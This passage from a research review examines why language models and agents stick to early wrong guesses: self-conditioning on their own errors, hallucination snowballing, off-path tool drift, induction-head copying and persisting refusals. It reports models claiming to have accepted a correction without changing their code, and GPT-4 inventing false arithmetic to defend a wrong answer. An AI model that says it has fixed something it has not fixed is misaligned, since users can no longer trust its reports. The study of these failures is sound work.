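| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

In writing tasks, models often made the change without mentioning it. In coding tasks, they acknowledged the correction 7.1 percentage points more often than they revised the code. So between 7.1% and 13.6% of coding replies acknowledged the correction without acting on it. The upper bound is the share of replies that did not revise the code. A reply such as "You're right, customers can have several orders" is therefore not good evidence that the program now handles several orders. Most replies did include a revision, though, and across all tasks Flash revised slightly more often than it acknowledged the correction.

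All of these results come from two models in the same family, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers, including its own. Structural traces of an earlier interpretation are hard to detect in code. The judge may have missed some, which would make the coding figures too low, or mistaken ordinary bugs for them, which would make the figures too high.

Experiments with coding agents show a similar gap between handling the latest request and getting the whole program right. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), users added requirements in stages. When a requirement contained new information, the agents implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt 77.3% of the time. When they received a report that a stage had failed its checks, they made that stage fully correct within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. Some remaining faults were requirements the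 agents had never finished, and others were features that later edits had broken, so leftover assumptions are only one possible cause.

### Is the request to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They see early guessing as a reasonable result of training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. They think the trouble starts because people express themselves differently and leave things out, while a model interprets them as it would an average user. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment also rarely object to a wrong assumption. When one of them adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model may treat this as a further detail and conclude that the user has accepted the rest of its answer.

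Liu and colleagues divide the model's task into two steps, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The probability of a response R in a conversation C is the sum of P(R | I) × P(I | C) over every possible user intention I. The researchers assume that a model's ability to carry out a known intention, P(R | I), stays about the same in a long conversation. The drop in performance must then come from P(I | C), which describes how the model infers the intention. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 92.7% with complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came one piece at a time. If a wrong reading never leads to a right answer, the model must have understood the user in about 52% of cases (48.5 ÷ 92.7).

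They argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That is true when a user never mentions a requirement, but in the experiment the user had supplied every piece by the last turn, and models did nearly as well as usual when they received the same pieces in a list. The researchers also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models as evidence, but they appear to have misread the earlier results, in which models kept about 61% of their performance on average. Later work suggests that training can help a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer until it had the details raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

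As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a mediator, a separate model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from examples, each pairing a failed conversation with the complete instruction for the same task. Five examples per task were enough. One rule is to assume that users are not satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it.

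The researchers tested the method on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with five runs per instruction. They revealed the pieces in a logical order, so that a confusing sequence could not be the cause of any failure. The average scores were:

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per turn | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
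| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2's four separate scores for complete instructions average 91.1%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. Rewriting recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried an ordinary summary of the conversation, which reached 54.7%, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, which reached 56.5%. They conclude that the model had the facts but lacked information about how the user wanted to apply them.

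These results show that most of the loss is avoidable without changing the assistant. They do not show that the loss came from misunderstanding users, because the method both gives the assistant a clear, complete request and removes its own earlier answers. One of the mediator's rules is to take information only from the user and ignore what the AI wrote. Rewriting would therefore help even if early wrong answers were the whole problem.

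Two further conditions would distinguish between the explanations. One would add the rewritten request to the end of the original conversation, keeping the old answers in the context. The other would delete the old answers and leave the user's messages unchanged. The list of pieces in the original experiment comes close to the second condition, since it contains the user's fragments with no clearer wording and no earlier answers. Models kept 95.1% of their performance with this list, which is hard to explain if how users expressed themselves was the main obstacle. Unlike a real conversation, though, the list includes a useful instruction to take every point into account.

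Rewriting recovered less than the list did, perhaps because the mediator reads the assistant's wrong answers. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), GPT-5-mini had to extract the user's requirements from split conversations for the assistant to work from. When GPT-5-mini could see the assistant's replies, final accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no intervention. Telling it to consider only what the user said did not solve the problem, so the researchers removed the replies before the extraction.

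Both explanations can be partly right. Liu and colleagues give a plausible reason why models guess, and a user who never states a requirement will get a poor answer whatever the context contains. But when the user has supplied every requirement and the model still fails, the model's earlier answers are a more likely cause than an unclear request.

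## Errors that make further errors more likely

An early assumption is only one kind of mistake that can stay in the context. Wrong sums, missed records and false statements stay there too, and a long task gives a model many chances to make them. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The probability that t steps in a row are all correct is then

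pᵗ

At p = 0.99, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps and to 37% after 100. The number of steps H that a model can complete flawlessly with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, raising p from 99% to 99.9% extends H from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress, since a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

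The formula assumes that p never changes and that one error ruins the run. Self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors, violates the first assumption. It raises the error rate only after the first error, so the chance of a flawless run stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its context is free of errors and on 5% afterward. Over 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is still 37%, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5.

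Errors may cluster in the same runs because some runs are harder than others, in which case an early error would predict later ones without causing them. To test whether early errors cause later ones, a researcher has to change the errors in the history while keeping the task the same.

### A running total over 100 turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a random whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. In the main experiments the model had to reply with the total and no written reasoning.

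The researchers scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model updated its own previous total correctly. A model that wrongly replied 67 after "coach" would still get credit for replying 3 after "doubt", because 67 − 64 = 3. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors, not just passing on an old one.

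The seven models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping a running total.

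The growing length of the context and the errors in it could each explain the decline. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past replies with artificial ones, in the same format, that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, the length is probably responsible. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong totals rises is due to the errors, because the number of turns is the same.

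With an error-free history, the seven models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. Three much bigger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still near-perfect at turn 100, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length over 100 turns. It had not removed self-conditioning, because these three also became less accurate when the history contained wrong totals, and more so as the share of wrong totals increased.

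The experiment shows a weakness in the biggest models that this task would seldom expose by itself, because a model that is nearly always right rarely produces a history full of errors. The weakness would matter more on harder work, where the model makes more mistakes.

The experiment is strong evidence that wrong answers in the context cause further wrong answers when a model carries out a fixed procedure. It does not test how a model chooses a procedure, because the user specifies every step and each turn has one right answer, so the model has no other approach to consider. In the login example, the assistant could search the logs and edit the code without error and still be investigating the wrong cause.

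### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models that write a reasoning trace before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were. Ordinary Gemma3 models that were simply asked to think step by step still became less accurate as errors accumulated. The researchers caution, however, that artificial histories are hard to construct when each reply also contains reasoning.

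They suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results, may make it less likely to continue patterns in its context. The software also removed each turn's reasoning trace before the next turn, so the model worked on each turn more independently. The researchers read the traces and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals.

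The running-sum task allows that kind of independence because every word the user has sent is still in the context, so a model can add them up again. An agent that has already changed files and settings cannot set its earlier work aside as easily. The result also may not carry over to recent Claude models, which keep their old reasoning traces by default.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context led reasoning models to make errors with a similar structure, even when the solutions were explicitly marked as wrong. Extra training and cleaning up the context helped, but neither fully restored the performance of a fresh start. The two findings are compatible if wrong text causes further errors only when the model uses it. A reasoning model can ignore an old total and add up the words again, but a wrong draft of the problem it is now solving is harder to ignore.

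Reasoning also reduces the number of errors in the first place. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one per 9,750 words.

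When a model did not use such reasoning, asking it to check its total before each reply did not reliably remove self-conditioning, but showing it only the most recent turns reduced the effect.

### One error that lasts and many new ones

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between the parts of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts separately, using Qwen3-8B without reasoning. In each run, the model received 400 records one at a time, each containing a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in the context, whether right or wrong.

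The model counted the records correctly all 8,000 times across 20 runs. The rate of errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data do not rule out a doubling between the two halves of a run. The model clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates. Its rate of first errors on that task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, and a second set of runs on another machine gave nearly the same result.

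Much of this rise occurred because the later steps were harder. A code can only recur after 150 or 300 records once the run is long enough, and in the second half the model missed 28 of 160 such duplicates. When codes recurred after 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

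The rise can be explained without self-conditioning. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, the rate of duplicate errors still rose from 0.11% (3 of 2,682 steps) to 1.3% (5 of 385). Eight errors are too few for firm conclusions, but the result agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy can fall even with an error-free history. A rising error rate should therefore not automatically count as self-conditioning.

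In a further experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies at around step 100 to the true number plus ten, then let the run continue for about 100 more steps. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct itself. This differs from what Sinha and colleagues found, because each new count was one more than the last, so the model would have made no further mistakes by their measure of turn accuracy. The instructions also called for a running count, so it was reasonable to continue from the previous reply.

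An early wrong assumption can persist in the same way. If the login assistant has wrongly written that expired tokens are the cause, every later step can follow correctly from that statement. The assistant may not make new errors any more often, so a test that counts only new errors would not detect the mistaken assumption.

When every later message began with the true count, all 20 runs recovered from the planted error within two steps. Serval then tested a harder case, with irrelevant text before each message. Over 200 steps, this text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, but no run made one when the true count also came before each message. A single reminder after the first error was less effective. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and only four returned and kept it until the end.

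These results come from one small model counting by ones, with reminders that were always correct. In real work, the harness would need a reliable source for the true count.

### Defending a wrong answer

Errors can also build on one another within a single reply. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The numbers were all prime, and no such senators or connections existed.

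Both models nearly always started with "Yes" or "No", which forced them to answer before working anything out. They were often wrong, with an average accuracy of 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, and they followed each wrong answer with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So in most cases the models had made a claim they could identify as false when asked about it separately, and the claim fitted an answer they had already given. The researchers call this effect hallucination snowballing.

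The correct answer to these checks was always no, so a model that generally tended to say no would have done well without recognising any errors. But GPT-4 had wrongly said yes to most of the senator and flight questions, which suggests that it had no such tendency.

The researchers used the new session to test the justification, not the original question. They used greedy decoding, so asking the original question again should have produced the same wrong answer. This differs from path dependence in a long session, where a fresh start may give a better answer. The models did better when they reasoned before answering. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", they answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in an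 early reasoning step led to others.

### Whether larger models snowball more

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in longer texts. Four Qwen3 models wrote about several hundred topics without a reasoning trace, and Claude, with access to web search, judged whether each claim had support. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. The figures below cover only texts that contained both kinds, which excludes topics the model knew nothing about:

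| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. The ratio of the false-claim rate after false claims to the rate after true ones does rise with size, but the difference between the two rates is 6 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and stays at 20 or 21 for the three larger models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the ratio rises mainly because false claims after true ones become rarer. The larger models were also more accurate overall, with 65% of Qwen3-8B's claims supported, compared with 37% of Qwen3-0.6B's. When Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on fewer topics with greedy decoding, the ratio was always above 1 but did not rise steadily with size.

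The table alone does not show that one false claim causes the next. A model may have learned about a scientist's discoveries but not her childhood, and then get three claims about her childhood wrong in a row. Leaving out texts that are entirely true or entirely false does not rule out this explanation.

Chakrabarti therefore had a larger model score the possible next tokens alongside the model that was writing. Where the two disagreed strongly, the software made tokens with unusually large disagreements less likely, while holding the average disagreement constant. Across six models from three families, this intervention reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the text by 35% to 74%. When the software intervened only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed.

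This shows that a model can often avoid the second false claim even though the first is still in its context. It is less clear that the first claim caused the second, because the intervention uses the larger model's probabilities and some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge. A more direct test is to correct only the first false claim and let the model write the rest again. Sinha and colleagues did the equivalent with the running totals.

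### Agents that leave the usual path

Agents with tools often repeat mistakes too. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 20% of those on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one of the categories they counted, the agent notices that something has failed but blames the wrong cause because of its own earlier output, much as the login assistant did. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an early mistake or wrong assumption persists because agents make local fixes instead of rechecking their assumptions. Both analyses classify failures after the fact, so they can't show whether the agent would have succeeded without the earlier error.

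*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to a causal test. It uses about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, each tried 108 practical tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. Lee then focused on the 515 cases in which the same model succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others.

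In these cases, an off-path call raised the probability that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The calculation covers 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and accounts for some runs using unusual tools more than others. The increase was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 points in runs that succeeded.

Lee argues that this effect is causal because every comparison uses the same model and task, so the runs differ only through random sampling. The design rules out differences in ability and difficulty as explanations for why one run succeeded and another failed. But the off-path calls within a run were not assigned at random. An agent chooses each call in response to what it has just read, so one event can lead to several unusual calls. If a website returns an error, for example, the agent may need three calls to an uncommon tool to get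 around it, and the first wouldn't have caused the other two. Adjusting for each run's average doesn't solve this, because the cause lies in one part of the run. Agents also retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors, and if that tool was off-path, the retry would count as further drift.

Trouble may also cause off-path calls, as well as result from them. Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to about the same extent during the first half, and a clear difference appeared only near the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but it would also fit an agent that starts trying other tools because it is already failing. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved event in a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success. He proposes copying runs partway through and steering some of the copies back to the usual tools, which would settle much of the question.

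Even if all 22.7 points were causal, the effect would fade quickly. If each call depends only on the one before it, an off-path call raises the probability of another off-path call by about 5 points two calls later (0.227²) and by about 1 point three calls later. In an example from Lee, one run of the model GLM-4.6 finished a task in six steps. Another run made the same first five choices, then switched to a different tool and made 32 more off-path calls without finishing. An effect of this size cannot on its own explain so many off-path calls.

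Off-path calls are also not necessarily errors, since a less common tool may work just as well. Runs that left the usual path earlier were no more likely to fail, but this does not establish that early choices matter little, because Lee's measure records only the names of the tools and not which interpretation an agent has settled on. A login assistant that investigates expired tokens and one that investigates the stale cache would both read files, search logs and run commands, so they could get the same score.

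## Why next-token training and attention favour continuing

Experiments that plant errors in a session or delete a model's earlier replies show that earlier text affects what the model writes next, but they don't show how. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which can operate together but make different predictions. If a model treats its earlier guess as information about the facts, it should keep the guess even when it rewords it. If it copies earlier text, it should also repeat wording and formatting that contain no claim about the task.

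### Learning from writers who knew the answer

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they usually knew things they did not write down. An engineer who posts "the login tokens had expired" has normally checked. A model therefore predicts the rest of the post better if it treats the sentence as evidence that the tokens had expired and that a fix for them will follow. The same sentence is much weaker evidence when the model has produced it as a guess, because nobody has checked.

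*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem with a puzzle called prize-or-frog. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

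The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Suppose the model now has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks at random and gets box 1. Its context contains "box 1", exactly as if the expert had made the choice, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and his co-authors call this a self-delusion.

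The mistake is to apply Bayes' rule as if the choice carried information. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. When the expert chooses box 1,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. The model was equally likely to pick box 1 in either case, so for its own choice both numbers should be ½:

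P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The word "do" marks an intervention, which means that something outside the usual process set the value. Using an observed value as evidence is called conditioning. The two calculations give these results:

| | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Prize in box 1, before the choice | 50% | 50% |
| Prize in box 1, after the choice of box 1 | 100% | 50% |
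| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 100% | 50% |
| Correct if the choice came from | the expert | the model |

In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use a farmer's lawn sprinkler to explain the same distinction. The season affects how long the sprinkler usually runs, so a neighbour who sees it run for ten minutes learns something about the season. But if the farmer runs it for ten minutes as an experiment, the running time gives no information about the season.

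The login example works the same way. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that when engineers write down a cause, they name the true one 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Reading an engineer's statement that the tokens have expired should then raise the probability of that cause from 50% to 89%, and lower the stale cache from 30% to 7% and the clocks from 20% to 4%. These are almost the same as the late figures of 90%, 6% and 4%. A model could reach those figures by treating one of its own guesses as if an informed engineer had written it. If it treated the guess as an intervention, the probabilities would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

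### Repeating a choice that failed

A wrong guess would matter less if later results could correct it. Ortega and his co-authors simulated this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An imperfect expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model is given these figures but not which machine is best, and it plays 20 rounds by sampling from its prediction of the expert's next choice.

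In two of three runs where the model conditioned on its earlier choices, it settled on a wrong machine. In one of them it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. In three runs where the model treated its earlier choices as interventions, it tried more machines and mostly chose the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains it. An expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one (60% against 10%), so conditioning on a choice multiplies the odds that the machine is the best, relative to any other, by 6. A round without a payout multiplies those odds by ⅓ (25% against 75%), so choosing a machine and losing doubles them. If the model treats its choices as interventions, only the result changes the odds, and a loss cuts them to a third.

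*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes similar behaviour in real language models playing a game of this type with ten options. The small model Gemma2 2B gave an action a higher probability the more often it appeared in the context. The researchers call this frequency bias, and it leads a model to repeat actions even when they bring little reward. The larger Gemma2 27B did not show this bias but still explored too little, because it strongly favoured the best of the few actions it had already tried. This also narrows the options, but it uses the results and requires no self-delusion. Frequency bias may also have an explanation other than self-delusion, since a model that simply copied the most common action in its context would behave in the same way.

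### When the delusion does not arise

Self-delusion requires a fact that influenced the writers of the training text but is hidden from the model. If the model is given the prize's location, conditioning and intervention give the same answer, because the choice of box then adds no information. Ortega and his co-authors expect the difference to be small when the context reveals the hidden fact, and large when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more evidence.

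This predicts that an earlier guess should have the most influence when the evidence leaves several answers open. Hou and Tang's puzzle results fit this prediction well, since an earlier answer made almost no difference once only one solution was possible.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests more directly how inserted claims compete with a model's existing preference. The researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning in a grid task and added a sentence, including the words "Looking at the grid again", that said its second-choice move was correct. They then made it choose at once. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it always switched to the inserted move. It switched in 90.0% of cases when that probability was between 85% and 95%, and in 62.5% when it was 95% or above. Comparison with a neutral sentence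 of similar form showed that the effect came mainly from the inserted sentence's content. A single unsupported claim can therefore outweigh a strong preference. But the claim was worded as the result of a second look, so a model might give it more weight than a plain repetition of an old guess.

A model could also learn to treat its own words differently. The markers in a chat show which text came from the model, and Ortega and his co-authors prove that suitable training can teach a model to treat its past actions as interventions. Their method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and indicates the right action at each step of the model's own run. Ordinary web text does not provide this. Their paper predates ChatGPT and uses an imaginary example, in which a fast-food assistant keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it to tacos. The paper explains why a pure predictor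 would hold on to its own guesses, but it does not measure how far today's assistants do so.

### How examples add up

A session usually contains many replies that point the same way, so the effect of one guess is only part of the question. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how examples accumulate. They use "belief" for the probability that a model's answers imply for a hidden concept, such as a personality it is supposed to imitate. After N examples that all fit the concept, the belief is

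p = σ(b + γN^(1−α)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number b is the logarithm of the odds before any examples, and it is negative if the concept starts out unlikely. γ sets how much the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count for less than the one before. The function σ turns log odds back into a probability. The result is an S-shaped curve when one plots it against N^(1−α), with slow change at first, then a rapid shift, then a plateau. The shift is halfway complete when the log odds reach zero, at

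N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the belief starts at 2%. It is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64.

To test the formula, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to questions such as whether it would say a given statement. The answers all fitted one of five personas, among them a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. In some runs the researchers also steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its hidden state, which moved the curve left or right, as if it had changed b. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at an average of 0.98 across the five personas.

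That is a very close fit, but the test was easier than it might seem because the held-back data covered the same personas as the fitting data, only at different steering strengths. The researchers fitted the formula's four adjustable numbers to averages over many contexts. The model dates from 2024, and the examples came from the researchers, not the model.

If a model's own replies count in the same way, the formula predicts that its confidence in a favoured first guess will rise quickly. The expired-token explanation starts at 50%, which means b = 0, so it is already at the steepest part of the curve. With the same γ and α as before, five supporting replies would take it to 90%, while an approach that started at 2% would need about 38. One more reply can therefore make a large difference near the midpoint and almost none later on. The experiment does not show whether a model gives its own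 replies as much weight as supplied examples.

### Belief or copying?

An S-shaped curve can also come from copying. Each layer of a language model runs many attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads. Some of these, called induction heads, continue sequences that have occurred before. Suppose the context contains "stale cache" and the model has just written "stale". An induction head finds the earlier "stale" and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "cache". It can do this without representing what a cache is or whether one caused the failure. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022 as a possible basis for learning from examples in the context.

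Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to find out which account is right. They arranged 16 ordinary nouns in a four-by-four grid or a ring and generated text by walking at random from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict a word that could come next. A model that copied would base its prediction on which words had followed which earlier in the text, while one that inferred the layout would represent the whole grid or ring. The researchers mention an earlier analysis in which Arditi argued that induction heads fully explain how the model learns such walks.

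When half the text came from the grid and half from the ring, using the same words, the researchers could recover both layouts from the model's hidden states. The layouts occupied separate directions that did not interfere with each other. The researchers argue that copying would have blended the two layouts into one.

They then took pairs of 1,400-token contexts, one from each layout, that ended on the same word. While the model processed the ring context, they replaced its hidden state at the last word with the one from the grid context. Replacing it at layer 16 moved the model's predictions 60% of the way from the ring to the grid. Replacing it at layer 26 moved them 86% of the way, and at layer 30, 99%. The last figure is unsurprising because the hidden state so close to the output already contains nearly the whole prediction.

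After the replacement, the model also favoured grid neighbours whose connection had never appeared in the ring context. Kowalyshyn and her co-authors take this as a sign that the model does more than copy. But the replacement state came from the grid context, where the model could have copied those connections. A 1,400-step walk over a grid with 24 connections uses each one about 58 times on average. Steering gives better evidence for a general representation of the layout. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states to new ring contexts moved predictions 45% of the way to the grid, while adding a random list of numbers of the same size moved them 2%.

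The researchers conclude that inference and copying operate side by side. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes, and it included none of the model's own writing. To compare their roles in path dependence, one could paraphrase a model's old replies. If the login assistant's replies about expired tokens kept their meaning but shared no wording or format, copying should weaken but inference from the guess should not.

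### Attention to earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs that agents imitate their own earlier replies, a tendency they call conversational inertia. In eight environments, including mazes, a simulated shop and household tasks, they measured the attention from each new token to different parts of the context. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in the model's last layer.

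Much of the attention went to tokens at similar positions in earlier replies. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position in earlier ones. This appears as a diagonal line in a chart with the new reply on one axis and an old one on the other. The researchers counted attention as diagonal if it fell within five tokens of the matching position.

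As a session grew longer, the agent's earlier replies received a steadily larger share of attention. The share going to the user's messages stayed about the same, and the share going to the system's instructions fell. Each turn adds both a reply and a new message from the environment, so the growing amount of text cannot by itself explain why only the replies' share rose.

The researchers also planted short move histories in the context of agents navigating a maze. All the agents started from the same position with the same goal, but the context showed either four direct moves (left, left, up, up) or four that went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents with the back-and-forth history did much worse, even when they could see only their six most recent turns. With that limit, they reached the goal in 3.1% of 64 attempts. The planted moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the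 agents' own moves had continued the pattern. An early history can therefore keep affecting an agent after the software has deleted it. However, the two routes may also have shown the agents different parts of the maze, which could explain some of the difference.

The maze experiment supports a causal effect of earlier moves, but it does not show that diagonal attention produces that effect. An attention weight does not show what information passes between two positions or whether later parts of the model use it. Averaging over heads can also hide a few heads that do most of the copying. The diagonal pattern may instead result from replies sharing a format. Agents often write every reply in the same format, such as a thought followed by an action, and attending to the position of the last action is useful when writing the next one. In one of the mazes Wan and colleagues examined, the diagonal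 pattern was strong even though the replies were diverse.

Wan and his co-authors point out that training a model to prefer answers from shorter contexts reduced diagonal attention and improved performance. They do not claim this proves that diagonal attention is harmful, and such training changes much else in the model. A stronger test would be to block only the attention from each new token to the matching positions in earlier replies, and check whether the agent then tried different actions. For comparison, the test would also block the same amount of attention to other positions.

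### Does one answer set the next?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether a type of behaviour persists from one answer to the next, and whether the model's hidden states reflect this. They looked at false answers to trivia questions, refusals of harmful requests, and sycophancy. They ran three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, through 100 conversations for each of six sets of questions.

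They described each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Each answer is in one of two states. It either shows the behaviour (+) or does not (−). The chance of staying in the same state is P(+|+) in the first case and P(−|−) in the second. The sum of the two is the trace of the chain:

trace = P(+|+) + P(−|−) = 1 + λ

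λ equals P(+|+) − P(+|−), the probability of + after a + minus its probability after a −. If the previous answer makes no difference, λ is 0 and the trace is 1. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after answering, so λ is 0.57 and the trace is 1.57.

The average trace over all six sets was 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59, and lowest for false answers, at 1.12 and 1.13. Among newer commercial models, traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers did not test the newer models on refusals.

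In such a chain, the influence of one answer is multiplied by λ at every turn. A refusal on SORRY-Bench raises the probability of refusing the next request by 57 percentage points, but after five turns the difference falls to 0.57⁵, or about 6 points. For false answers, with a λ of 0.13, it is below 2 points after two turns. Simhi and her co-authors found that answers two and three turns back also had some influence, so the real decline is probably slower. Even so, persistence from one answer to the next cannot by itself explain why a model would stay with an approach for dozens of turns. Each new reply would have to renew the effect, as the moves in the maze did.

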